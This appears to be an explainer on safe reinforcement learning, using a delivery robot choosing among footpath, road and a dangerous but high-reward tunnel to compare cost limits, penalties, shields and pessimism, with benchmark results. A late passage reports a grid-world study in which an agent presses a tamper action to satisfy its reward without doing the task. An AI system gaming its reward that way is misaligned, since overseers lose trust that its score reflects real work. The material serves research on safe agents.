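# Cautious AI agents when the dangerous action pays the most

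## Background: reward, cost and the main ways to make an agent cautious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from a numerical score, the reward, that follows its actions. Nobody supplies the correct action for each situation, so the program tries things, or studies a record of what others tried, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Researchers have used the method to play board games and video games, control robots and train language models. The behaviour with the best score may also injure people or break rules, and safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with this problem.

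Researchers have developed several quite different ways to make an agent cautious. A reward-seeking agent will avoid harmful actions anyway when they also score badly. Keeping it cautious is much harder when the most harmful action available also earns the most reward.

### Agents, states and policies

The agent is the program that learns and acts, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent observes a state, a description of the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position, battery charge and the parcels on board. For a language model that works as an agent, the state is roughly the text so far, and an action is the next reply or command. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may be random. For example, the robot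 might take one street on 70% of trips and another on the rest.

Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor (explained below). "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Whether this holds depends on what information the designer includes in the state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that receives only its current camera image. Two identical images can occur at different speeds, so the same action can lead to different outcomes. The designer can fix this by adding velocity or a few recent images to the state. Hazards must also be reflected in the state,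 because otherwise the policy cannot respond to them.

What the agent maximises is normally the sum of rewards over time. Bista illustrates the difference with a drone that serves as a flying base station for mobile users. With a low battery, the drone can stay above a dense crowd and collect high rewards for a few more minutes, or leave to recharge and collect little for a while. The first choice wins on the next reward and may lose the whole mission. The quantity that captures this is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

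G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Both the environment and the policy can involve chance, so the agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over everything that might happen.

Murphy (2024), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it favours rewards that arrive early. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent prefers the quicker route. With γ = 0, the agent ignores everything except the next reward. 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.95 suits an agent with about 20 steps left. Discounting also shrinks future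 losses, and at γ = 0.95 a loss 50 steps away counts for less than 8% of its full size.

### A robot with three routes

A small example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. A delivery robot makes many trips between the same two points, choosing one of three routes each time.

| Route | Reward per trip | Chance of an accident | Accidents expected in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 4 | none | 0 |
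| Road | 6 | 1% | 10 |
| Tunnel | 10 | 20% | 200 |

The reward is only for the delivery, so a trip through the tunnel scores 10 whether or not the robot hits someone on the way. The tunnel is both the dangerous option and the one with the highest reward.

A policy for this robot is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1: f for the footpath, r for the road and t for the tunnel. The expected reward per trip is 4f + 6r + 10t, and the expected number of accidents per trip is 0.01r + 0.2t. A robot that splits its trips evenly between the footpath and the tunnel gets an average reward of 7 and has an accident on one trip in ten. A robot that always takes the road gets an average reward of 6 and has an accident on one trip in a hundred.

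The example is a very simple MDP with one state. The robot takes one action, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Murphy's survey calls such problems bandits, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, where a player must also learn which of several levers pays best. Since no trip affects the next, discounting doesn't matter, and the routes can be compared by their average rewards.

### How the agent estimates what an action is worth

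The table lists true values, which a learning agent has to estimate. Most methods in this field work with Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent had exact Q-values for the best policy, it could act well just by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

One widely used algorithm, Q-learning, corrects its estimates after every step:

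new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the reward plus the most the agent now expects from the new state, minus what it had expected before. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Part of that evidence, the value of the new state, is itself an estimate, so an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

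There is no next state for the robot, so the formula reduces to a running average. Suppose the tunnel's estimate starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The estimate is 1 after one tunnel trip, 1.9 after two, 2.71 after three, and about 9.6 after thirty. In larger problems, a table can't hold an entry for every state, so a neural network supplies the estimates instead. The network also produces estimates for situations that nobody has tried, and the data may do nothing to keep those estimates accurate.

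An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated reward may never learn that another action is better, so most algorithms add some exploration. Under the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. With ε at 0.1 and correct estimates, the robot would take the tunnel on 93% of trips and each of the other routes on about 3%. Boltzmann exploration makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its estimated reward. At a temperature of 1, the setting Murphy uses for illustration, the robot would take the tunnel on 98% of trips, the road on just under 2%, and the footpath on about one in 400. Both rules use only estimated reward, so the accidents don't affect these percentages.

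### Learning by acting and learning from a record

In online learning, the agent gathers its own experience. It acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. It can correct its mistakes, but only after making them. If the robot tried each route a hundred times to find out how dangerous they are, it would have about 21 accidents, 20 of them in the tunnel. Rare harms take longer to show up. A hundred trips on the road have a 37% chance of passing without an accident, and the road would then look as safe as the footpath.

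Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, distinguish two requirements that people often confuse. Safe deployment requires only the finished policy to follow the safety rules, while safe exploration requires every intermediate policy during training to follow them too. They consider safe exploration harder and note that fewer studies address it. Methods that achieve it usually need some knowledge of the danger before training begins.

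Offline learning avoids the trial trips. The agent must learn a new policy from a fixed dataset without acting at all. The data were recorded under another policy, called the behaviour policy, which may be a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of several. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, identifies distributional shift as the central difficulty. Because the new policy differs from the behaviour policy, it leads the agent into situations that the data cover thinly or not at all. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), standard online algorithms can fail catastrophically when run on fixed datasets, because their value estimates become badly wrong for states outside the data.

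A cautious dispatcher who runs the robot for a year might log thousands of footpath and road trips but only three through the tunnel. There is a 51% chance that all three were free of accidents. An agent that learns from this log has almost no evidence about the tunnel and cannot send the robot back to collect more. An online agent could resolve the same uncertainty, but only by risking more tunnel trips. Many practical systems combine the two approaches, learning a first policy from recorded data and then continuing to learn in operation.

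### Why harm often has a score of its own

The robot's reward doesn't account for accidents, and a designer can fix this in two ways. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an accident happens. The other is to leave the reward unchanged and keep a second score, the cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking. In the example, the cost is 1 for a trip with an accident and 0 for a trip without one, so the expected cost per trip is 0 on the footpath, 0.01 on the road and 0.2 in the tunnel.

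The "reward hypothesis" offers a reasonable argument for using a single score. As Murphy describes it, the hypothesis holds that anything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. On that view, an accident is a negative reward of the right size, and a second score adds nothing. Murphy leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, since that depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

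The objections are mostly practical and concern the difficulty of setting a penalty "of the right size". *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that too heavy a penalty can keep an agent from exploring enough to learn its task, while one that is too light can have hazardous consequences. Bista gives the example of a collision with a penalty of 100 points. An agent may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere, if the designer misjudged the scale, or if the value estimates are poor in unfamiliar situations. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) compares a merged score to a hand-picked Lagrange multiplier (the amount of reward an algorithm subtracts for each unit of cost) and acknowledges that this may work in simple problems.

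People often find it easier to state a tolerable level of harm than an exchange rate between harm and reward. A city might readily agree that delivery robots should have no more than one accident in 10,000 trips, but struggle to say how many parcels an accident is worth. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated training environments released in 2019, follows this reasoning and supplies cost functions alongside the reward function. OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that earns reward for getting from one point to another quickly but is constrained by traffic safety standards. OpenAI acknowledged that the field had not agreed on the right formalism. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed that researchers standardise on constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping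 its cost within a limit.

Keeping reward and cost as separate scores also shows how much harm a policy causes, which a merged total can hide. A total of 5 could come from a harmless policy that earns 5 or from one that earns 25 and loses 20 to accidents. With separate scores, an agent can learn separate value estimates for future reward and future cost. Bista discounts cost in the same way as reward, whereas Xu and colleagues define it as a plain sum, which gives an accident late in a long task its full weight.

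A cost function covers only harms that somebody has thought of and found a way to measure. Murphy recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an agent that maximises the number of paper clips converts the whole world into a factory, because its user forgot to rule that out. A cost function would help only if the user had remembered to include that rule.

### Five families of caution

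Most methods for cautious agents belong to one of five families, and some systems combine several. With a cost limit, the agent looks for the highest expected reward among policies whose expected cost stays below a set figure. A penalty subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, and the multiplier is either fixed by the designer or adjusted by the algorithm during training. A shield blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one from an environment model learned from samples. A pessimistic agent uses a low estimate of each option's value when the evidence is uncertain, for instance with a value function that *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as strictly a lower bound on the true one. The last family keeps the agent close to a trusted policy, whose behaviour people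 already know to be acceptable, such as that of a careful human operator.

When the tunnel's reward is 10, each of the five kinds of caution has to keep the robot out of the tunnel even though it would gain 4 more there than on the road. Xu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best safe policy by breaking the safety limit. Suppose the tunnel's reward rises to 100 while its accident rate stays at 20%. The gain over the road grows from 4 per trip to 94. A thousand tunnel trips would earn 100,000, compared with 6,000 on the road, and would still cause about 200 accidents. Which of the five kinds of caution would still keep the robot out of the tunnel?

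## When the dangerous option has the highest reward

Xu and colleagues take the idea of a tempting policy from *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, which defines it for a constrained MDP. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function and a cost limit κ (kappa), the largest expected cost that the designer will accept. Write V_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π (pi), and V_c(π) for its expected total cost. Then:

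- π is feasible if V_c(π) ≤ κ.
- π* is optimal if it is feasible and no feasible policy has a higher V_r.
- π is tempting if V_r(π) > V_r(π*).

Every tempting policy breaks the cost limit, even though cost doesn't appear in the last line. This is because a tempting policy earns more than π*, and by definition no policy within the limit does.

Suppose the city accepts at most 10 accidents in 1,000 trips, so that κ = 0.01. The best feasible policy is then to take the road every time, for an average reward of 6. Replacing one road trip with a tunnel trip would gain 4 in reward, but to stay within the limit the robot would also have to move 19 other road trips to the footpath, losing 38. Taking the tunnel every time is a tempting policy. So is taking it on one trip in a hundred and the road otherwise, which earns 6.04 on average and causes 11.9 accidents per 1,000 trips. Taking the footpath nine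 times out of ten and the tunnel otherwise is unsafe but not tempting. It causes 20 accidents per 1,000 trips and earns only 4.6 on average, so a reward-seeking agent has no reason to settle on it.

Changing the limit κ changes which policies are tempting. At κ = 0.2, every policy is feasible and the tunnel is the best route. At κ = 0, only the footpath is feasible, and both the tunnel and the road are tempting.

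Without tempting policies, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. No policy earns more reward than π*, so an algorithm that ignores cost can find it. Ties are a small exception. If the tunnel had a reward of 6, the same as the road, no policy would be tempting, but an agent that considered only reward might still choose the tunnel. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It assumes that every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the cost limit, and proves that the best feasible policy then uses the whole limit, as the road does here.

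### Three explanations for a high score

These definitions use the true reward and cost. A learning agent has only estimates of what its designer chose to measure, so a score of 10 for the tunnel could mean three different things.

The dangerous option may appear to have the highest reward only because of an estimation error. Suppose a robot can take a road or a tunnel where accidents are more common. The tunnel's true average reward is 5, less than the road's, because the robot often gets stuck there, but three lucky trips averaged 10. An agent with accurate estimates would avoid the tunnel without any safety rule.

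The reward could also be correct but omit the harm. The robot does earn 10 per trip, but it has an accident on one tunnel trip in five, and nobody records the accidents. More trips only confirm the reward of 10. Under the designer's cost function, every policy has a cost of zero, so none counts as tempting.

Finally, the robot might have accurate estimates of both the reward, 10, and the accident rate, 20%, and the two conflict. Better data won't resolve that conflict, so some rule has to keep the robot out. The formal definition describes this situation.

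A method that works for one of these three cases may not help with another. Doubting high reward estimates helps when the problem is estimation error. If the reward omits the harm, someone has to supply information about accidents. If the reward and the harm are both known, the agent needs a limit on accidents or a penalty for them. Real problems often combine the three cases, for instance when the designer measures accidents but has seen too few to estimate their rate.

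### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

Estimation errors matter more than one might expect, because an agent that picks the highest estimate also tends to pick an estimate that is too high. Suppose all three routes truly pay 6, and each estimate is off by 1, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. The highest of the three is 5 only if all the errors are downward, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise it is 7. Its average is

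7/8 × 7 + 1/8 × 5 = 6.75

so the chosen route pays 0.75 less than the robot expected, on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. They give an example with three options that are all worth zero, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes. If the estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the option that looks best is overestimated by 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the article reported. In a correction to the article, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation. The average overestimate is 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the gap between the true values is 1, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 when the gap is 2.

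The choice itself need not be bad. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate. In the example with three equal routes, the robot loses nothing by its choice. But when some estimates are much noisier than others, the choice suffers too. Suppose the robot knows from thousands of trips that the road's reward is 6. The tunnel's true reward is 5, but the robot's estimate comes from three trips and has a standard error of 3. There is a 37% chance that the tunnel looks better than the road. When it does, the robot expects a reward of about 8.1 on average but gets 5. This gives an advantage to options the agent has rarely tried, and people usually have good reasons for rarely trying the dangerous ones.

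Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It combines each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, giving less weight to noisier estimates. If other routes typically pay 6, with a standard deviation of 2, then the tunnel's estimate of 10 from three trips shrinks to

6 + 4/(4 + 9) × (10 − 6) ≈ 7.2

where 4 and 9 are the squares of 2 and 3. This is a more realistic figure, but it is still higher than the road's 6, so the robot still takes the tunnel. If 300 trips also average 10, the standard error falls to 0.3 and the adjusted estimate is 9.9. The correction fades as evidence accumulates. That is sensible if the worry is an estimation error, and no protection if the tunnel really pays 10.

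*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that the right correction also depends on its purpose. It distinguishes overestimation of the winner's value from regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option.

More data doesn't always help, because the model behind the estimates may have the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on its data, past treatments were assigned at random, and the analysts use separate samples to choose a treatment and to evaluate it. Yet the chosen treatment can have an estimated benefit at least half as large as the best achievable benefit and a true benefit of zero. This happens because optimisation selects a treatment for which the model fits badly, and the model's average accuracy elsewhere does not reveal the problem.

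### Measuring how closely reward and harm move together

An agent may move towards harm long before it reaches a tempting policy. Reward-risk coupling is the degree to which changes that raise reward also raise expected harm. Fan and colleagues measure it locally, using gradients. The reward gradient g_r lists, for each adjustable parameter of the policy, the rate at which expected reward rises as that parameter increases. The cost gradient g_c does the same for expected cost. Their inner product is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If it is positive, a small step in the direction that raises reward fastest also raises cost. Fan and colleagues call this a gradient conflict.

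Let r and t be the shares of the robot's trips that go by road and by tunnel, with the rest going by footpath. The expected reward is 4 + 2r + 6t and the expected cost is 0.01r + 0.2t. Their gradients are (2, 6) and (0.01, 0.2), and the inner product is 2 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.22. If the operator deducts 50 from the reward for every accident, an average road trip scores 5.5 and an average tunnel trip scores 0. The reward gradient becomes (1.5, −4), and the inner product falls to −0.785. A small step up the reward gradient now lowers the accident rate, and with κ still at 0.01, no policy is tempting.

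The sizes of the gradients matter as well as the sign of their inner product. Fan and colleagues show that when the inner product is positive, an agent below its cost limit can gain reward by accepting more cost. For small steps along the cost gradient g_c, the reward gained per unit of added cost is the inner product divided by the squared length of g_c. For the robot, this is about 30 units of reward for each additional expected accident. If the tunnel's reward rises to 100, the sign stays the same but the rate rises to about 480.

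Gradient conflict and temptation are different. The inner product of 1.22 doesn't depend on the cost limit, so it is the same at κ = 0.2, where there is no temptation. It also describes only small changes to the policy, so even when it is negative, a very different policy could earn more and break the limit.

### Which benchmark tasks are tempting

One way to test whether a task's rewards lead an agent into danger in practice is to train an agent that ignores cost and see what it does. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *CRAX* on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO stayed within the cost limit of 25 per episode in two of the eight tasks at the first level, one at the second and none at the third. In the tasks where PPO was safe, a cautious method's safety record is little evidence that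 it would give up reward to avoid danger. PPO exceeding the limit is weaker evidence that the dangerous option has a higher reward, because an agent can also exceed the limit through poor control. One also has to check that the unsafe agent earns more reward than the best safe one.

In lava worlds, a common safety test, the dangerous action usually doesn't earn the highest reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes one where the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Safety and reward can still conflict there, because discounting can favour a short path near the edge over a longer, safer one. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training. In a second world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary, with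 a reward of −1 for being caught. The unshielded agent kept getting caught and its reward stayed low, so an agent that was better at maximising reward would also have been safer. In such cases the shield protects an agent that has not yet learned to avoid accidents, and doesn't have to stop one that gains reward from them.

The dangerous option is a little more tempting in navigation tasks. In the Goal task, a robot collects reward by reaching a series of targets, and touching hazards counts toward a safety limit. In the episode that Tomilin and colleagues illustrate, PPO went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, an algorithm that switches to reducing hazard contact whenever it exceeds the limit, went around most of them and reached 31, about 6% fewer.

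Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, measured how often reward and cost conflict on such tasks. They count a conflict when the agent is over its cost limit and its planned exploration step would either increase cost or reduce reward. This happened in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps in navigation, and fewer than 2% in one task where the robot pushes an object, because the obstacles are sparse. Their method for resolving conflicts made little difference there. Most of the problems came from agents underestimating cost early in training, when they had met few hazards. In the terms used above, this is an estimation error about the harm. Li and colleagues measure conflict over actions and Fan and colleagues over policy parameters, so their figures are not directly comparable.

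Circle and running tasks are built to reward unsafe behavior. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Circle as a task where reward is highest on a circle wider than the safe region, so an agent must leave that region to follow the ideal path. At the hardest level, Tomilin and colleagues' PPO agent spent an entire episode orbiting outside the boundary. In running tasks, the agent earns reward for speed and incurs cost above a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues set that limit relative to the speed an unconstrained agent of the same shape reaches, which practically guarantees a conflict between reward and safety.

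*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* also tests agents trained to respect a cost limit, slightly distorting their observations in ways chosen to raise reward as much as possible. For a simulated car in the running task, average reward rose from 561 to 625 and cost from 0.16 to 184, as one would expect with a tempting policy nearby. For the car in the Circle task, cost rose to 89 but reward fell from 447 to 296, so the distortion mainly disrupted its driving. That result isn't evidence of temptation, even though the task has tempting policies.

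A task that rewards dangerous behavior can't test an agent's caution if the agent isn't skilled enough to take the dangerous option. When Li and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run under a speed limit, none of the methods they compared with their own made it walk fast enough to reach the limit, so those agents' low safety penalties don't show caution. An agent can also keep harm low by giving up on the task. Li and colleagues set the limit on safety penalties close to zero in a driving simulator to make conflicts frequent. In 2,000 overtaking tests, one rival method had 97 collisions and ran out of time 887 times, while theirs had 99 collisions and never ran out of time. They trained each method only once in this simulator, so the difference of two collisions means little, but the difference in timeouts is large.

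To find out when caution fails, an experimenter has to vary how strongly reward and safety conflict. CRAX has an adjustable cost limit, and its harder levels shrink the safe area in Circle and add hazards in Goal. These changes make the agent give up more reward to stay safe, but they don't raise the reward for the dangerous behaviour itself.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) comes closer to that. In its grid world, the agent could press a tamper action that satisfied its reward without solving the task, and the experimenters varied the penalty for each press. The agent solved the task in 1 of 20 training runs with no penalty, in 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. At 0.1, the agent still pressed at least once per episode in 7 of the 20 runs, and it learned more slowly than without a tamper action. At 0.01, the best policy still included one press at the start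 of each episode. The agent's choice depends on the reward from a press minus the penalty, so lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, which reduced the number of successful runs from 20 to 3, has the same effect on that choice as raising the reward by 0.09.

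## Limits on expected harm

When reward and harm are both known and conflict, the most direct rule is a ceiling on the harm. A constrained MDP turns that rule into an optimisation problem:

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

As before, V_r(π) is the expected return, V_c(π) the expected total cost and κ the cost limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and counts a limit on expected total cost, V_c(π) ≤ κ, among the most popular. One reason is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the same techniques can handle both.

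The cost can be as simple as 1 when the agent breaks a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, as in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022), where the episode ends at the first violation. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a violation, which makes κ easier to choose. In the paper's main example, a cart has to carry an upright pole past an obstacle that hangs over the track. The cart can get through only by letting the pole tip, which risks dropping it.

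### The robot under a 5% limit

Suppose the city accepts accidents on 5% of the delivery robot's trips, a looser limit than the 1% used earlier. With f, r and t as the shares of trips by footpath, road and tunnel, the problem is:

maximise 4f + 6r + 10t

subject to 0.01r + 0.2t ≤ 0.05 and f + r + t = 1, with no share below zero

If the robot takes the road on every trip, its expected harm is 0.01 per trip, which leaves 0.04 of the allowance. Switching a trip from the road to the tunnel adds 0.19 to that trip's expected harm, so the robot can switch at most 0.04/0.19 of its trips. Under the best policy, it therefore chooses at random on each trip, taking the tunnel about 21% of the time, and its average reward is 6.84. In 1,000 trips, it causes about 8 accidents on the road and 42 in the tunnel.

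Now let the tunnel's reward grow while its accident rate stays at 20%.

| Tunnel reward | Best policy | Average reward | Accidents expected in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% road, 21% tunnel | 6.84 | 50 |
| 40 | 79% road, 21% tunnel | 13.2 | 50 |
| 100 | 75% footpath, 25% tunnel | 28 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 75% footpath, 25% tunnel | 253 | 50 |

The robot gives up the road, which is less dangerous than the tunnel, to save its whole accident allowance for the tunnel. Compared with the footpath, the robot earns 2 more per trip on the road and has 0.01 more accidents, which is 200 units of extra reward per accident. In the tunnel, it earns 30 extra per accident when the tunnel's reward is 10, and 480 when the reward is 100. The rates for the road and tunnel are equal when the tunnel's reward is 44. Above that, the robot does better by taking the footpath on three trips out of four and the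 tunnel on the fourth.

Raising the reward beyond that point changes nothing. Tunnel trips alone can use up the allowance, so they can never exceed 0.05/0.20 = 25% of all trips. The limit keeps expected accidents at 50, but it doesn't keep the robot out of the tunnel. Even under the stricter 1% limit, the robot takes the road every time only up to a tunnel reward of 44. Above that, it takes the tunnel on one trip in 20.

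This assumes that the 20% is right. If the tunnel's high reward is an estimation error, the limit still caps the accidents, but the robot uses up its accident allowance on a route that isn't worth taking. If nobody records the accidents, the limit has no effect and the robot takes the tunnel on every trip.

### Why the best policy is often random

A single state makes the robot's problem easy to solve by hand. For larger problems with known probabilities, Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, use a method that they attribute to the researcher Eitan Altman. Let y(s, a) be the long-run share of steps that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The task is then to

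maximise Σ r(s, a) y(s, a), subject to Σ c(s, a) y(s, a) ≤ κ

where r and c are the average reward and cost. The shares must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of the unknown shares, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves. Dividing y(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a there. For the robot, the shares are just f, r and t.

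Zheng and Ratliff tried this on a problem with three states. The agent could stay where it was, with no reward and no cost, or move to the next state, with a random reward and a random cost. Without a limit, the best policy was to keep moving. With the average cost limited to 0.2 per step, the best policy moved at random, with some chance of staying put in every state. Their algorithm wasn't given the rewards and costs in advance. It chose policies using high estimates of both, and it stayed within the limit throughout the experiment while approaching the best policy the limit allowed. It did have to be given a description of how actions lead from state to state and a cautious policy to start from.

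For comparison, another agent maximized a single score, the reward minus a fixed penalty per unit of cost. With a penalty of 1.9, the agent always moved and broke the limit, and with 2.1 it stayed in one state forever. Neither penalty produced the mixture, because an agent with a single score can settle on one best action in each state.

An optimal policy under limits on expected harm needs little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on long-run average cost, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which every fixed policy eventually settles into a single group of states. A robot that crosses a city with thousands of junctions under one accident limit would need to choose randomly at no more than one of them.

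### The best policy uses the whole limit

In the table above, the robot always causes exactly as many accidents as the city allows. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, the paper that defined tempting policies, proves the general lemma that whenever a problem has a tempting policy, the optimal policy has an expected cost of exactly κ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimal policy π* costs less than κ. Some tempting policy π′ earns more than π*, and it costs more than κ. Before each episode, toss a biased coin and follow π′ with probability

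α = (κ − V_c(π*)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π*))

and π* otherwise. This mixture costs exactly κ on average, so it is feasible. Its expected reward lies between those of the two policies and is therefore higher than that of π*, so π* was not optimal after all. If π* is "always the road" and π′ is "always the tunnel", then α = 0.04/0.19, which is the 21% found above.

The lemma requires the agent to toss the coin and remember the result for the whole episode, so the paper enlarges the set of policies to include ones that can do both. Without randomness the lemma can fail. A robot that had to commit to a single route for all its trips would choose the road and cause 10 accidents in 1,000 trips, well under the limit of 50, even though the tunnel would earn more. The paper adds that most environments don't need the enlarged set, because the ordinary policies already include some with a cost of exactly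 κ. That is plausible, but the existence of such a policy doesn't show that it earns the most.

The equality also holds only on average. Under the 5% limit, the robot averages 50 accidents per 1,000 trips, but the chance of more than 50 in any given 1,000 trips is about 46%.

If there is a tempting policy, an agent that optimises well will bring the accident rate up to the bound set by κ. A city that chose 5% as an outer bound, expecting the real rate to be much lower, would then have an accident rate of 5%.

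### Small errors near the limit

An agent whose expected harm is already at the limit has no margin for mistakes. One source of mistakes during training is the gradient conflict that Fan and colleagues describe, in which the step that raises reward fastest also pushes expected harm over the limit. After training, errors in what the agent observes can also push it over.

The distorted-observation test described earlier, from the paper with the lemma, covered a drone and a four-legged "ant" as well as the car. Each did the running task and the Circle task. For each of these six combinations, the researchers trained agents from five random seeds, using an algorithm that enforces the cost limit with a learned penalty, and evaluated each agent for 50 episodes. At every step, they ignored cost and searched a small range around the true observation for the false one that would lead the agent to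 the action with the highest estimated reward.

A second set of agents was trained on observations falsified in this way and had to learn to respect the limit despite the errors. The table gives average reward and cost per episode.

| Task | Reward, true → false observations | Cost, true → false observations | Reward after robust training, true observations | Cost after robust training, false observations |
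|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 625 | 0.16 → 184 | 498 (11% less) | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 79 | 226 (35% less) | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 | 596 (15% less) | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 | 275 (39% less) | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 | 358 (49% less) | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 | 123 (34% less) | 3.0 |

In four of the six tasks, the errors raised both reward and cost. Someone who monitored only the reward would have thought the agent had improved. In Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, errors chosen to raise reward caused clearly more harm than errors chosen to raise cost.

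Drone-Circle is the clearest exception. Its reward collapsed and its cost rose much less than elsewhere, which suggests that the drone mostly lost control rather than finding a more rewarding and more dangerous way to fly.

Robust training worked best in Car-Run, where it kept the cost near zero and reduced reward by 11%. In Drone-Circle it reduced reward by about half. Training on random errors gave less protection, and agents trained that way in Car-Run still reached a cost of 184 when the errors were chosen to raise reward. Ordinary sensor noise would rarely be as harmful as these deliberately chosen errors. *TCRL* (2026) describes a later training method against errors that are linked from one step to the next. In tests on four tasks, it reduced cost under such errors by a factor of up to 191 and raised reward by a factor of up to 1.34.

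### Averages can hide disasters

A limit on expected harm permits catastrophes if they are rare enough. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers this unacceptable for systems in which a single failure would be catastrophic. For example, a robot that causes a minor injury, scored as 1, on one trip in 20 has the same expected harm per trip, 0.05, as a robot that causes a disaster, scored as 100, on one trip in 2,000. Any limit that permits the first robot also permits the second.

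Averaging can also concentrate the harm on some people. Suppose half of the robot's trips serve a district where the tunnel gives a reward of 100, and half serve a district where it gives 10. If the 5% limit applies to the average over both, the best policy is to take the tunnel on half the trips in the first district and always use the footpath in the second. The accident rate is then 10% in the first district and zero in the second.

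*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result on a double pendulum, in experiments designed to make task performance and safety conflict. Two algorithms with limits on average harm learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some runs looked like those of an agent with no limit, even though the pendulum's motion involved no chance.

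In ordinary MDPs, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that with limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. For instance, the robot keeps to the footpath in the second district and earns 4 per trip, although a 5% limit for that district alone would let it earn 6.84. Limits that apply to every run separately don't have this problem.

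Researchers have proposed several stricter limits in response. If one of these limits rules out policies that the old one allowed and allows no new ones, the best achievable reward either stays the same or falls.

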